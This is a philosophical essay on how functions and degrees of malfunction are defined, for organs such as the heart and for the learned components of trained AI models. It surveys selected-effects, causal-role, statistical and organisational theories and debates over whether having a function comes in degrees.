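# Degrees of function and malfunction in the learned parts of AI systems

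## Functions, malfunctions and the parts of a trained model

The function of a thing is what the thing is for. Doctors speak of the functions of organs, engineers of the functions of machine parts, and AI researchers of the functions of pieces inside a trained model. Anything with a function can fall short of it by a little or a lot. Philosophers of biology have written at length about what gives a thing its function. But as Schwartz (2007) complains in *Defining Dysfunction*, they have mostly ignored failure, including the question of how weak a performance has to be to count as a failure.

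Schwartz opens with Mr. Smith, a 70-year-old patient who has trouble breathing. His ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pushes out in each contraction, has dropped to 20%, compared with an average of 60%. After an earlier heart attack it had stayed at around 50%, which is below average but within the normal range. His heart still pumps, but at a third of the usual strength, and fluid is leaking from the veins in his lungs.

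To call a heart or a detector partly broken, one has to know both what it is for and how well it ought to do it. Mr. Smith's heart can be compared with other hearts and with his own heart last year. Suppose that a detector trained to find people in pictures from a warehouse camera finds nine out of ten. Whether it is partly broken depends on whether nine in ten is the best anyone can do with that camera, whether it found 99 in 100 until somebody moved the lamps, and whether its maker promised 95.

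### Two distinctions

A heart pumps blood, makes noise, gives off heat and burns glucose, but only pumping is its function. The rest are side effects, and being useful does not turn a side effect into a function. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but Voltaire made fun of the idea that they exist for that purpose (Krohs 2023, *Function*).

A theory of function also has to separate having a function from performing it, because a thing can have a function that it does not or cannot perform. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the example of a can opener that cannot open a can. It is still a can opener, because opening cans is what it is for. She calls what a thing is for, as opposed to what it merely does, its "proper function". Malfunction is any falling short of a proper function, and dysfunction is a lasting lack, whole or partial, of the capacity to perform it.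 A healthy heart does not become dysfunctional by skipping a beat.

Philosophers often call this notion of function "normative", which can mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most who use the word mean only that malfunction is possible, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Theories of function are now usually tested on whether they capture the two distinctions and whether the functions they describe explain something, though the encyclopedia's *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that not everyone accepts these tests.

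### Where the standard comes from

The most influential family of theories defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. This definition counts too many things as functions. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, so letting the current through would be its function. The definition also leaves it unclear how a broken X, which does not produce Z, could still have Z as its function.

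Later writers fixed both faults by appealing to selection. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, holds that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Selection acted on earlier traits of the same type, so a heart can have the function of pumping even if it cannot pump. Millikan's version is broader and is meant to cover words, customs, tools and learned behaviour as well as organs. Roughly, an item has a proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists because they did. It can also inherit a function from whatever produced it, if the producer normally does its own job by making such things. On this selected-effects account, an item fails when it does not do what its ancestors did that explains why it exists.

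On this account, an exact double of a person, formed by chance, would have a heart with no function, and nothing in its body could be defective. Millikan accepts this strange consequence. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, nevertheless reports that many philosophers think the selected effects account is the most promising way to ground biological functions in natural facts.

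In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins explains what a whole system can do by the simpler things its parts can do, without appealing to history. On an assembly line, each worker's function is whatever we cite about that worker in explaining how the line makes the product. Cummins's definition is relative to an analysis of what the system can do. A part x has the function of doing F when x can do F inside the system and a sound analysis of the system's capacity relies in part on x's ability to do F.

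Cummins's definition requires that a part "is capable of" performing its function, so a part cannot have a function that it is unable to perform. A heart that is too leaky to sustain life, because of a hole in the wall between its chambers, therefore lacks the function of circulating enough blood. A causal-role analysis can trace every step from Mr. Smith's weak heartbeat to the fluid in his lungs, but it supplies no standard that the heart has failed to meet. Millikan answers that Cummins has explained what it is for something to function *as* a pump, which is different from having pumping as its purpose. Clouds, for example, function as rain-makers in the water cycle but have no purpose. In a later essay on biological functions, she objects to readers who set her against Cummins, since she regards both notions as legitimate and the functions they pick out as overlapping.

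Christopher Boorse, in defining disease, uses a statistical standard. He compares each part with the same part in a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of one species. A part's normal function is its statistically typical contribution, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction, and a part falls short when its ability drops below typical efficiency. By this standard, babies who cannot walk have nothing wrong with their legs, because being unable to walk is typical at their age. Mr. Smith's heart falls short because it works less well than is typical for men of 70. How to define "typical" numerically is a further problem.

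Organisational theories tie functions to the upkeep of the living system instead. The heart circulates the oxygen and nutrients that keep the body alive, including the heart's own cells. An effect that helps to maintain the system in this circular way is a function, whatever its evolutionary past. An animal can live without using its reproductive organs, but Krohs describes the reply that these organs help to maintain the organisation, which passes from parents to offspring. On these theories, a part fails when it does less than the rest of the system needs. This standard suits a weak heart fairly well, since a heart that lets the lungs fill with fluid is pumping too little blood. The standard is harder to apply to a part that contributes nothing, because on a strict reading such a part has lost its function along with its effect.

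The obvious standard for an artefact is what somebody intended it to do. Schwartz's example is a cheap laser printer for home offices, which is slower and less sharp than most on the market but in perfect working order. If printers of that model leave the factory printing anywhere from eight to twelve pages a minute, the manufacturer's specifications, the advertising and the ordinary buyer's understanding determine which speeds are acceptable. Users can also confer functions by themselves. Cummins allows that if somebody regularly uses a block of wood to hold a door open, that is its function. He even grants that in some contexts we may properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents although it cannot do so. He sets such talk aside because the brains, organisms and societies that scientists analyse mostly have no designers, or none whose plans would help. Designers and users may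 disagree, so a thing can meet one standard but not the other.

*A Relic of Design* (2022) argues that the selected-effects account fails in physiology and that biologists should abandon the notion of function altogether. Even if that is right about organs, the argument applies less to machines, because people did want a warehouse detector to find something.

### What a trained model consists of

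Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights. The smallest working unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as turning negative numbers into zero. Models for text, and many for images, also contain attention heads, which work on sequences such as the words of a sentence or the patches of a picture. For each position, a head computes how relevant the other positions are and brings in information from them in proportion to their relevance.

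Researchers also study features, which are patterns of activity that correlate with some property of the input, such as an edge, a face or a sentence in French. A feature may sit in one neuron or be spread over many. The largest parts are whole modules, which developers train separately and then join together. The warehouse detector, for example, might pass its output to a program that steers a forklift. A reward model is another such module, a network whose scores developers use to train a second network. All of these, from neurons to modules, are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training.

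Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers choose the layout of the network, gather examples and pick a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the wanted ones and small when they are close. The weights usually start out random. The training program then runs some examples through the network, computes the loss, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower it. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the whole procedure starts again with new examples. This is gradient descent. For a single weight w the rule is

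new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w),

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by w, with an input of 2, a wanted output of 6 and the squared error as the loss. If w is 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope works out at −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises w to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero. A real detector has millions of weights and a loss averaged over many pictures, and its loss hardly ever gets to zero. Some shortfall from perfection is there from the first day of use.

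In ordinary training, the loss measures the output of the whole network, and no step assigns a job to a particular neuron. This makes the existing standards of failure hard to apply to a model's parts. The developers' intentions give a reasonably clear standard for the warehouse detector but almost none for one of its attention heads, which they may never have looked at. Boorse's reference class has no obvious counterpart, because the copies of a model all have the same weights and do not vary as hearts do. A detector also does nothing to keep itself alive. Cummins's analysis applies to any component but cannot supply a standard of failure. The selected-effects account applies only if adjustment by gradient descent counts as a kind of selection, which is an open question.

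### Four questions about degree

Someone who calls a component "partly functional" could mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The claim may be that an effect is a function only to some extent. Cummins ends his paper close to this view. He argues that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that what the parts do is simpler than, and different from, what the whole does, and that the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. Since this varies, how appropriate it is to speak of functions varies too, which he says is unavoidable. Kingsbury reports John Matthewson's point that supporters of selected-effects theories face a related difficulty, because natural selection comes in degrees and function does not seem to.

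What a thing's function is and how well it performs that function are separate questions. Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, separates them by asking first which effect is the function and then what level of that effect is enough. The heart's function is to pump blood, at about five litres a minute in a resting adult. A heart can pump poorly, but making less noise than other hearts is not a failing, because making noise is not its function. Some functions hardly have levels; a two-way switch, for example, either turns or does not.

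A capacity can also be more or less reliably present. Suppose three detectors each find 90% of the people in the warehouse. The first misses people at random. The second misses only the tenth of people who walk in a dark aisle. The third finds everybody on nine days and nobody on the tenth. An engineer would respond differently to each, even though all three have the same average.

Reliability also depends on which conditions one counts. Millikan's desk lamp gives light when she presses the switch, though not when it is unplugged or under water, and nobody considers it defective for that. Some selection-based theories therefore use the idea of selected dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. A low success rate is not always a sign of malfunction either, since most mating displays may well fail to attract a mate even though nothing is wrong with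 them.

Finally, people may mean the severity of the failure, which is how much harm it does. Cummins points out that a body with two kidneys does not normally need the left one to clear its wastes. A left kidney that stops completely may therefore do little harm, whereas Mr. Smith is in hospital even though his heart still works at a third of the average. A detector that misses one person in ten can do much more harm when it is used to stop forklifts than when it is used to count shoppers. Jerome Wakefield's definition of a disorder, which Schwartz discusses, lists harm and the failure of a mechanism as separate conditions.

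### Degree and vagueness

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, which is different from describing something that comes in degrees. An ejection fraction of 20% is an exact reading on a scale, but even a doctor who knows a patient's exact reading may be unsure whether "dysfunctional" applies at some level between 20% and 50%. Schramme notes that a heart that pumps no blood is clearly dysfunctional; the vagueness arises when a heart pumps some blood but perhaps not enough.

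Millikan distinguishes borderline members of a kind from defective ones. A monograph, she says, may be a borderline case of a book but is surely not a defective book, while the broken can opener is clearly a can opener, but a bad one. She objects to theories that start from successful cases and are then extended to cover failures, because they make failed behaviour only loosely purposive and set an arbitrary point at which behaviour stops being purposive. If she is right, Mr. Smith's heart is for pumping just as much as a marathon runner's is. She does allow borderline cases of having a proper function, but only for certain kinds of item, and she attributes them to a partial failure in whatever produced the item, not to the item's own weak performance. Likewise, we can know a detector's exact miss rate without knowing whether finding people is its function, or at what miss rate we should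 start to call it dysfunctional.

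## Does having a function come in degrees?

Storing bile is a function of the gall bladder, and nobody would add "to a fairly high degree". On the selected-effects account, though, the gall bladder has this function because of natural selection, and natural selection acts on some traits far more strongly than on others. John Matthewson pointed out the mismatch in a 2020 paper, *Does Proper Function Come in Degrees?*

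Matthewson's argument has three premises: a trait has a proper function because selection favoured it for one of its effects, selection comes in degrees, and proper functions, as philosophers and biologists normally speak of them, are all-or-nothing. The premises are consistent, because a continuous process can have an all-or-nothing result, as when steady heating brings water to the boil. But anyone who accepts all three has to explain how varying amounts of selection determine whether a trait has a function or lacks one. Without such an explanation, either functions come in degrees too, or they depend less on selection than supporters of the account believe. Matthewson sees no point in denying that selection varies, and he treats separating functions from selection as a last resort, so the remaining options are that a trait gains its function at some threshold of selection or that functions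 come in degrees.

He argues that the premise about ordinary speech reflects more than habit, because other theories rely on functions being all-or-nothing. If a raspberry's redness has the function of showing that the fruit is ripe, then a ripe raspberry ought to be red, and it is unclear what it would mean to say that it partially ought to be. But much of the example's force comes from the word "ought". If having a function implies only that malfunction is possible, a slight function is easier to understand as an effect that explains a small part of why the trait exists.

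### How selection varies

Selection favours some traits more strongly than others. Nostril hairs keep particles out of the airways, and a person without them may catch a few more respiratory infections. The CFTR channel, a protein gate, lets chloride ions cross cell membranes. When it does not work, water does not move properly through several tissues, which causes cystic fibrosis, with severe lung disease, poor digestion and infertility in men. Selection has favoured both traits, but it has favoured working CFTR channels far more strongly.

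Two effects of one structure can also differ in strength. The shape of the sclera, the white of the eye, matters for vision. Its pale colour contrasts with the iris and lets other people see where someone is looking, which helps people cooperate. A mutation that blurred an ancestral baby's sight would have been a much greater handicap than one that made its gaze harder to follow.

Selection can also be recent or long past. In the textbook story of the peppered moth, which simplifies the real history, pale moths were hard for birds to see on pale tree trunks. Soot then darkened the trunks and dark moths did better, until cleaner air made the trunks pale again. Selection favoured each colouring at a different time. Kingsbury finds this a less clear case of degree than the others, and she has a point, because the story describes a change in the direction of selection. It still raises the question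 of how long a function can last after selection for it stops.

Some groups are better suited to selection than others. Members of a species that fight over a scarce resource affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing a great deal more than widely scattered organisms with plenty of food, which hardly affect one another at all. Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a range from marginal to paradigmatic Darwinian populations. This matters for functions because selected-effects theories generally need a population, which Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines as individuals that affect one another's chances in this way. Molter (2019), in *Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality*, notes that on the orthodox view an organism either is or is not a member of a population, but argues that some lines of populations are still more Darwinian than others.

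These variations do not combine into a single quantity. A population is maximally connected when every member affects every other, but the strength of selection has no obvious maximum. There is also no common measure for comparing weak selection now with strong selection ten thousand generations ago. Matthewson doubts that anyone will ever be able to say that a trait is under selection "to degree 0.467", and he suspects that we may have to settle for rough categories such as marginal, moderate and paradigmatic. His argument requires only that amounts differ, but the lack of a common scale is a problem for a threshold, which has to be a point on some scale.

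### The search for a threshold

A threshold theory would amend the usual definition so that a proper function is an effect for which selection favoured a trait *to a sufficient degree*. People could then keep talking about functions as before, and the theories that depend on functions could stay unchanged.

If the threshold is the same for every trait and so low that any selection is enough, a huge number of effects become functions, because almost any feature has probably helped some ancestor slightly at some time. If it is so high that only the strongest or latest selection counts, the white of the eye no longer has the function of showing where one is looking, and a trait whose surroundings have recently changed may lose its function. A threshold between these extremes would need a justification, and Matthewson knows of no biological change that happens at any particular strength of selection.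 Blurring the boundary does not help, because a blurred boundary still has to be placed somewhere.

The threshold might instead vary with context. For example, one could count only the most strongly selected effect of each trait as its function, however weak the selection. Nostril hair would then keep its function, but the white of the eye would still lose one of its two functions, and there is no biological reason to rank effects within a trait but not across traits. Any other contextual rule would also need a biological justification.

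People could also set the threshold to suit their purposes. The law sets adulthood at eighteen in this way, and it works because nobody believes that maturity arrives overnight. A doctor and a field biologist could each require whatever amount of selection is convenient for their work. This kind of threshold is the easiest to defend in practice, but it gives up much of the appeal of the selected-effects account, on which functions were supposed to depend on natural facts and not on anybody's interests.

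Matthewson objects more generally that if the process that produces functions is graded, there is little reason to insist that functions are not. This objection is incomplete as it stands, because a graded cause can have a sharp result, as when heating water makes it boil. But boiling is a further event that heating causes, whereas on the selection-based account, having a function consists in having the right history, and that history varies by degrees.

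Existing definitions leave open whether function comes in degrees. Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2022), in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, complain that selected-effects theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to how much selection is enough. The most permissive definition they find is Paul Griffiths's, which counts any positive effect on fitness if omitting it from a model would make the model predict the course of evolution less well. Millikan and Neander use the words "because" and "caused", which suggest a stricter test, but they don't specify how strict. The difference matters most where luck plays a large part. Suppose a new trait in a small population has a 1% chance of spreading to every member, and a useful effect raises the chance to 1.1%. If the trait spreads, the effect is a function by Griffiths's test, although the trait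 owes its survival almost entirely to luck.

### The price of graded functions

If no threshold is satisfactory, the alternative is to say that an effect is a proper function to the degree that selection favoured the trait for it. This fits the examples well. Showing where someone is looking is less of a function of the white of the eye than helping the eye to see, and the function of dark colouring in moths diminishes as the trees turn pale. Matthewson leans towards this view because it follows the biology and needs no arbitrary line, but he spends much of his paper on its drawbacks.

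Some drawbacks of saying that functions come in degrees are mild. People would have to say that keeping the bear warm is *to a high degree* a function of a polar bear's coat. Biological functions would also become less like those of tools, since opening cans is usually the function of a can opener without qualification.

A more awkward result is that it would seldom be true that an effect is not a function at all. Philosophers' usual example of a mere side effect is the sound of the heart. But perhaps an ancestor with a very quiet heartbeat once died because nobody noticed that something was wrong. If so, making a noise is a function of the heart to some very small degree. Colin Klein suggested to Matthewson that selection can only favour noisy hearts over quiet ones if some quiet ones pump equally well, so a noise that inevitably comes with pumping would still be a pure side effect. Even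 with this limit, Matthewson expects there to be very many slight functions.

If almost every mechanism has dozens of slight functions, it can fail to perform any of them, so slight dysfunctions would be everywhere. This is a problem for theories on which a condition can only be a disease if some part of the body or mind fails to perform its function. That requirement is meant to stop a society from classing behavior as a disease just because it disapproves of it. For example, doctors once described a mental illness, drapetomania, that supposedly made slaves run away from their masters. On these theories, the runaways had no disease if none of their mechanisms was failing. But with so many slight functions to check, someone looking for a dysfunction in them would probably find one.

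One could reply that only the failure of a substantial function counts as pathology, but that still requires a threshold for "substantial". Or one could accept that pathology comes in degrees. Matthewson points out that many policies rely on a line between disease and health, for example to decide who should get government assistance or whether a treatment is a cure or an enhancement.

This problem is separate from Schwartz's question of how weak a heart must be before it is dysfunctional. A man who has lost all his nostril hair has completely lost a slight function, while Mr. Smith's heart partly fails at a very important one. We can't infer from the size of the shortfall how strongly selection favoured the effect, and a single figure combining the two could be the same for both men.

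The last problem concerns mental content. According to teleosemantic theories, what a mental state is about depends on the functions of the state or of the mechanisms that produce and use it, and error is a kind of malfunction. If functions come in degrees, perhaps having content does too, and Matthewson admits he does not know what a partial degree of content would be.

Some work on animal signals offers a partial answer. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao) defines a graded notion of content for models in which one organism sends signals and another acts on them. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (Shea 2022) gives the example of a signal with the content ⟨⅔, ⅓, 0⟩, with one number for each possible state of the world. The signal is largely correct in the first state, somewhat correct in the second and entirely wrong in the third.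 This shows that correctness can come in exact degrees. The signal is still fully a signal, however, so the example does not explain what it would be for something to be only slightly a representation.

### Is any selection enough?

Kingsbury argues that the line between no selection and some selection is a natural place for a threshold, which is the option Matthewson dismisses most quickly. On Kingsbury's view, any amount of selection for an effect makes that effect a full proper function.

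She starts from the accepted view that a trait can have several functions. Nobody supposed that all of them mattered equally to survival, and nobody refused to call the less important ones functions. Her rule produces an enormous number of functions, which she compares to causes. Any event has countless causes, though people mention only the ones that interest them. Likewise, our interests affect only which functions we notice.

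The danger is that useful accidents will count as functions. Kingsbury argues that they need not, because her rule requires at least that an ancestor had a heritable trait its competitors lacked, and that it left more offspring than they did because of something the trait did. A Bible in a soldier's breast pocket that stops a bullet does not meet this condition, because carrying a Bible there is not normally heritable. If his family makes it a tradition after he survives, carrying the Bible begins to look like a trait with a protective function, but that seems the right result. Holding up spectacles is not a function of noses, because there were never any noseless people who had fewer children as a result of being unable to wear spectacles.

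These cases are easy because neither the original Bible story nor the story of the noses involves any selection for the effect, so almost any selected-effects theory would give the same answers. Cases with very little selection are harder, and small changes to the examples produce them. Noses differ in shape, and some hold spectacles better than others. If a well-shaped nose ever helped one short-sighted ancestor to raise an extra child, it would seem to meet Kingsbury's condition. Christie and colleagues make a similar complaint about weak definitions in general. They observe that stethoscopes have saved many lives, so heart sounds may have a function if the slightest role in selection is enough. Kingsbury's requirement that competitors have heritable differences rules out many supposed functions of this kind, but not all. She acknowledges that it would take much more work to show that her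 rule draws the line between function and accident in the right place.

Whether the surplus of functions is harmless depends on what the functions are used to explain. It causes little trouble for explanations of why traits exist, because a list of causes can include minor ones. Kingsbury also makes a good case that Millikan's theory of mental content survives. On that theory, a belief's content depends on one particular function, which is to take part in inferences that lead to desires being satisfied. The belief that it will rain gets people to take umbrellas, and it normally helps them stay dry only if it does rain. The content of beliefs stays the same even if they also have a hundred trivial functions. The defence may not extend to theories such as Neander's, on which mental states have the function of carrying information, because slight selection for carrying other information could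 give a state a second content.

Surplus functions are a problem for theories of disease. Kingsbury doubts that anyone will base a diagnosis on a function so slight that nobody had noticed it. She may be right about most doctors, but a safeguard against invented diseases has to work against people with a motive to look for such functions. Her rule also makes some supposed diseases harder to dismiss. Someone who accepts graded functions can dismiss one as the failure of a very slight function, but on her view the function and its dysfunction are as real as any others. A separate requirement that the condition does harm, such as Wakefield's, would exclude many trivial cases. But slaveholders would have judged that drapetomania met this requirement, because they thought that running away did harm.

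Kingsbury has a better answer to the moth example. Matthewson objects that an all-or-nothing theory cannot describe a fading function. Kingsbury replies that dark and pale colouring both have the function of camouflage, to the same extent, and that a dark moth on a pale tree has a function it cannot perform there, so only the performance fades. The drawback is that functions then never expire, no matter how long ago selection stopped. Godfrey-Smith's version of the account avoids this by requiring selection in the recent past, but someone then has to decide what counts as recent.

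Kingsbury and Matthewson could agree on a trait's whole history and still disagree about whether the definition of "function" should include the amount of selection. Since there is no common scale for that amount, it seems better to leave it out. One can say that showing the direction of a gaze is a function of the white of the eye, and add that selection for it was weaker than selection for sight. This keeps Kingsbury's simple definition, but anyone who uses functions to decide what counts as a disease still has to say which functions matter, and selection alone does not determine that.

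### Selection in changing surroundings

Christie and colleagues object to the selected-effects account on other grounds. Its supporters say that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. But the function covers only the occasions when the trait was an advantage, and in a varying environment the other occasions can matter just as much to the explanation. Zebras' stripes, for instance, may put off biting flies only because most of the animals the flies feed on are plain. If striped animals became common, flies that preferred stripes would spread, and stripes would attract bites.

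Their main real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds fight for nest holes, while black-headed birds avoid fights and put more effort into their young. Biologists model this as a contest between "hawks" and "doves". Let V be the value of a nest hole and C the cost of a fight, with C greater than V. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets nothing, two doves get V/2 each, and two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average. If a proportion p of the birds are hawks, the average results are

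hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

dove: (1 − p)V/2.

Hawks and doves do equally well when the proportion of hawks, p, equals V/C, where V is the value of the nest hole and C is the harm from a fight. Below that proportion hawks do better and become more common, and above it they do worse and become rarer. If C is four times V, a quarter of the birds will be hawks, which is about the proportion of red-headed birds in the wild. On the selected-effects account, the aggression of red-headed birds has the function of winning nest holes. Christie and colleagues point out that this function does not explain why a quarter of the birds are aggressive, or why both types survive.

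*Function, explanation, and other biological concerns* (Matthewson and Lean, 2022) introduces eight commentaries on this challenge. A common reply is that the challenge demands too much. Kingsbury argues that a function explains why a particular bird has a trait, not how common the trait is, and that the function need only be part of the explanation. *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (Okasha, 2022) agrees that a partial explanation is enough, since even in the simplest cases a function leaves out the genetics and the available alternatives. Okasha thinks the account works well when selection leads to a stable balance, as with the finches. Each bird's behaviour is then the best response to what the others do, and aggression persists because it wins nest holes.

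Okasha finds a harder case in the side-blotched lizards of California. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak onto those territories to mate, so they do well against orange males. Blue-throated males, who defend smaller territories, do better than yellow males but lose to orange ones. The numbers of each type rise and fall in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and at any time most males follow a strategy that selection is working against. Okasha thinks that none of the strategies has a function, yet on the selected-effects account each has one, because each has had successful periods. If the account required a trait to be useful now, functions would keep "popping into and out of existence". Graded functions would rise and fall more smoothly but would not last any longer. Kingsbury could say of an individual orange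 male, as she does of the moths, that his aggression keeps its function while conditions are against it, but readers who share Okasha's intuition will think this gives the lizards too many functions.

Dewey (2022), in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, accepts that functions need only be part of the explanation, but asks why favourable effects should be the part that counts when other factors are just as necessary. Shea answers that a theory of mental content must define successful behaviour and identify the conditions that made it succeed, which is a good reason to consider only past successes. Dewey concedes that this might justify a small share of functions. But the answer does not apply to hearts and kidneys, and Shea does not claim that it does.

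### Rival theories

Matthewson ends by warning, with credit to Kim Sterelny, that switching to another theory of function may not avoid graded functions. Other theories rely on statistical normality or causal contribution, and these do not look all-or-nothing either.

This seems right about Boorse's statistical theory, which relies on what is typical of a reference class. An effect might help 95% of the class or only 5%, and it might help them a lot or hardly at all. Heart sounds now help to save some patients, but whether the sounds are therefore functional depends on how many people must benefit. Requiring a majority would be a simple rule, but nothing in biology changes at 50%. The moths are easier for the theory to handle because their history is irrelevant. Dark colouring on pale trees contributes little now, so it is not functional now. But while the trees are turning pale, the colouring's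 contribution shrinks gradually, and Boorse would have to say when it becomes too small. He too wants functions to be independent of anyone's interests, so drawing a line for convenience would be about as serious a problem for him as for the selected-effects theorist.

*Rethinking Biological Functions* objects that causal-role theories treat all causal roles alike, so that giving off heat is as much a function of a neuron as sending signals. Cummins can reply that whether a role counts as a function depends on the analysis. Giving off heat may have a place in an analysis of how the head stays warm, but not in an analysis of how the brain processes information. Within one analysis, a part either has the role or lacks it, although some parts contribute more than others. Cummins accepts that analyses themselves vary in how much they explain. He can let people's interests decide which analysis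 to use, because he never claimed that nature determines which roles are functions.

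## Partial success in selection-based accounts of function

The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but almost none of them do. A man releases them by the hundred million, and a sperm that dies on the way usually has nothing wrong with it. On the selected-effects account, fertilisation is still their function, since sperm exist today because of the few earlier sperm that fertilised eggs. A success rate close to zero can be normal, so the rate alone doesn't show how well something is working.

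In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini defend a rival theory, on which a part's functions are its regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Sperm seem to be a problem for this theory, because a sperm's chance of fertilising an egg is tiny, so fertilisation hardly looks regular. Their answer, which comes from earlier work by Piccinini and Justin Garson, uses conditional probability. A sperm's chance of fertilising an egg *given that it contributes to survival or reproduction at all* is close to 1, because it has hardly any other way to contribute.

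This conditional probability picks out the function well but cannot measure performance. Suppose an illness leaves a man's sperm barely able to swim, and each one's chance of fertilising an egg falls from one in a hundred million to one in a billion. The rare sperm that contributes anything still does so by fertilising an egg, so the conditional probability is as high as before. Detecting the problem requires comparing the new chance of fertilisation with the old one.

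Some low success rates disappear once the function is fully described. A uterus is empty most of the time, but Harriet Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, describe its function as responding to fertilisation by gestating a fetus, so an empty uterus is not failing. Sperm are harder to treat in this way. A healthy sperm can be in the right place at the right time and still not fertilise an egg, because there are millions of other sperm and usually only one egg.

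### Davies's objection

The selected-effects account is popular largely because it allows for the possibility that a part fails to perform its function. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* reports a near-universal consensus that theories based on what a part now contributes cannot explain dysfunction. Paul Sheldon Davies argues in *Malfunctions* (2000) that theories based on history cannot explain it either.

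Davies's argument is about which things belong to a functional kind. Every peppered moth has wings of some colour, and Davies calls wing colour in general a generic type. Selection favoured dark wings when soot blackened the trees, and he calls a successful version like this a selected functional type. On the usual definition, items of type T have the function F if earlier items of type T did F, doing F helped their owners leave more offspring than rivals who lacked T, and that is why there are items of type T today. Since the rivals had coloured wings too, T must mean the successful version throughout the definition, not wing colour in general.

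For hearts, the successful version is a heart that can pump. A heart that cannot pump lacks the property selection favoured, so it belongs only to the generic type, and the standard of pumping does not apply to it. If T is instead the generic type, it includes the broken heart, but pale wings then also have the function for which selection favoured dark ones. Davies concludes that malfunction in the historical sense is impossible. Metapsychology's review of his later book, *Norms of Nature*, suggests that any norm we apply to a broken organ comes from our own interests.

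Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument applies to fewer cases than Davies thinks. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then stopped once had the selected property. Davies assumes that an item must keep the property to stay in the kind, but the definition doesn't require this. His objection therefore affects only things that were faulty from the start. That still leaves a serious gap, because Millikan and Neander both count malformed organs among the failures they want to explain.

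To cover malformed organs, Sullivan-Bissett widens the kind at the last step of the definition. Selection favours an effect, but what parents pass on is a physical structure that normally produces it, and an item can have such a structure without producing the effect. On her proposal, an item belongs to the kind if it meets two conditions:

(a) it has one of a certain set of structural properties;

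(b) it descends from an item that had one of those properties, was able to do F, and owed its selection to doing F.

One rough way to define the set in (a) is by development. The item's genes must have been active in a way close enough to those of its successful ancestors to count as a "reasonable attempt" at making the same thing. Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in a single gene, TBX5, commonly leave a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart pumps less well than others, but it is clearly a heart, so it can malfunction. If development had produced only a shapeless lump of tissue, there would be no heart to malfunction.

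This answers Davies's charge that the definition shifts its meaning, because successful items can give rise to a slightly wider kind. But it depends heavily on the phrase "reasonable attempt". Sullivan-Bissett accepts that the phrase is vague and says that the width of the range depends on which structures selection acted on. The vagueness concerns what counts as a heart, not how well a heart works. An oddly built heart near the edge of the range might pump more strongly than one of ordinary build.

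Weak hearts are also a problem for Davies's own argument. If selection favoured the ability to pump, a Holt-Oram heart has that ability and belongs to the selected type. His argument would then exclude only hearts that cannot pump at all. Oddly, a heart at 1% of normal strength would be a very bad heart, while one at zero would not be a heart of the relevant kind. Davies could answer that selection favoured *strong* pumping, so weak hearts lack the selected property just as pale moths lack dark wings. But past hearts varied in strength, and Maarten Franssen points out in reply to Davies that selection can favour a trait for its average contribution, even if the trait did nothing for some of its owners. If the selected type included weak hearts in the past, a heart cannot be excluded from it now for being weak.

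Partial performers therefore weaken the objection considerably, but they do not show that a weak heart is *supposed* to pump harder than it does. That claim requires a standard for how hard a heart should pump, as well as the weak heart's membership of the kind.

### Near and distant effects

The heart beats, which moves blood around the body. This brings nutrients to the cells and so keeps the animal alive. How well a heart is doing depends on which of these effects one considers. If a clot blocks an artery, the heart may beat at full strength but move much less blood around the body.

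Fagerberg and Garson hold that the heart's only function is its nearest effect, beating, which it does not produce by doing something else. On their view, the effects that follow from beating are either benefits of the heart performing its function or functions of a larger system.

They argue that parts of a body are meant to do different things. If distant effects were functions, the heart, the liver and the lungs would all have the same function, keeping the animal alive. They also argue that when one faulty part stops an engine, every part is failing to make the car go, but it would be silly to replace them all. Neander had made a similar point about infertility. If a woman's fallopian tubes are blocked, her ovaries cannot help her to conceive, yet no biologist says they are malfunctioning. Finally, an animal that never meets a mate does not have diseased organs, although all its organs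 are failing to contribute to reproduction.

These are good reasons to look at near effects when searching for the faulty part, but weaker reasons to deny that distant effects are functions. A biologist who asks what a zebra's stripes are for wants to hear about biting flies, but their nearest effect is only to reflect light in a certain pattern. Fagerberg and Garson treat "the stripes deter flies" as shorthand for a longer statement about a near function and its benefits. But selection favoured stripes because of what the reflected light did to the flies, so it seems arbitrary to count only the reflection as their function.

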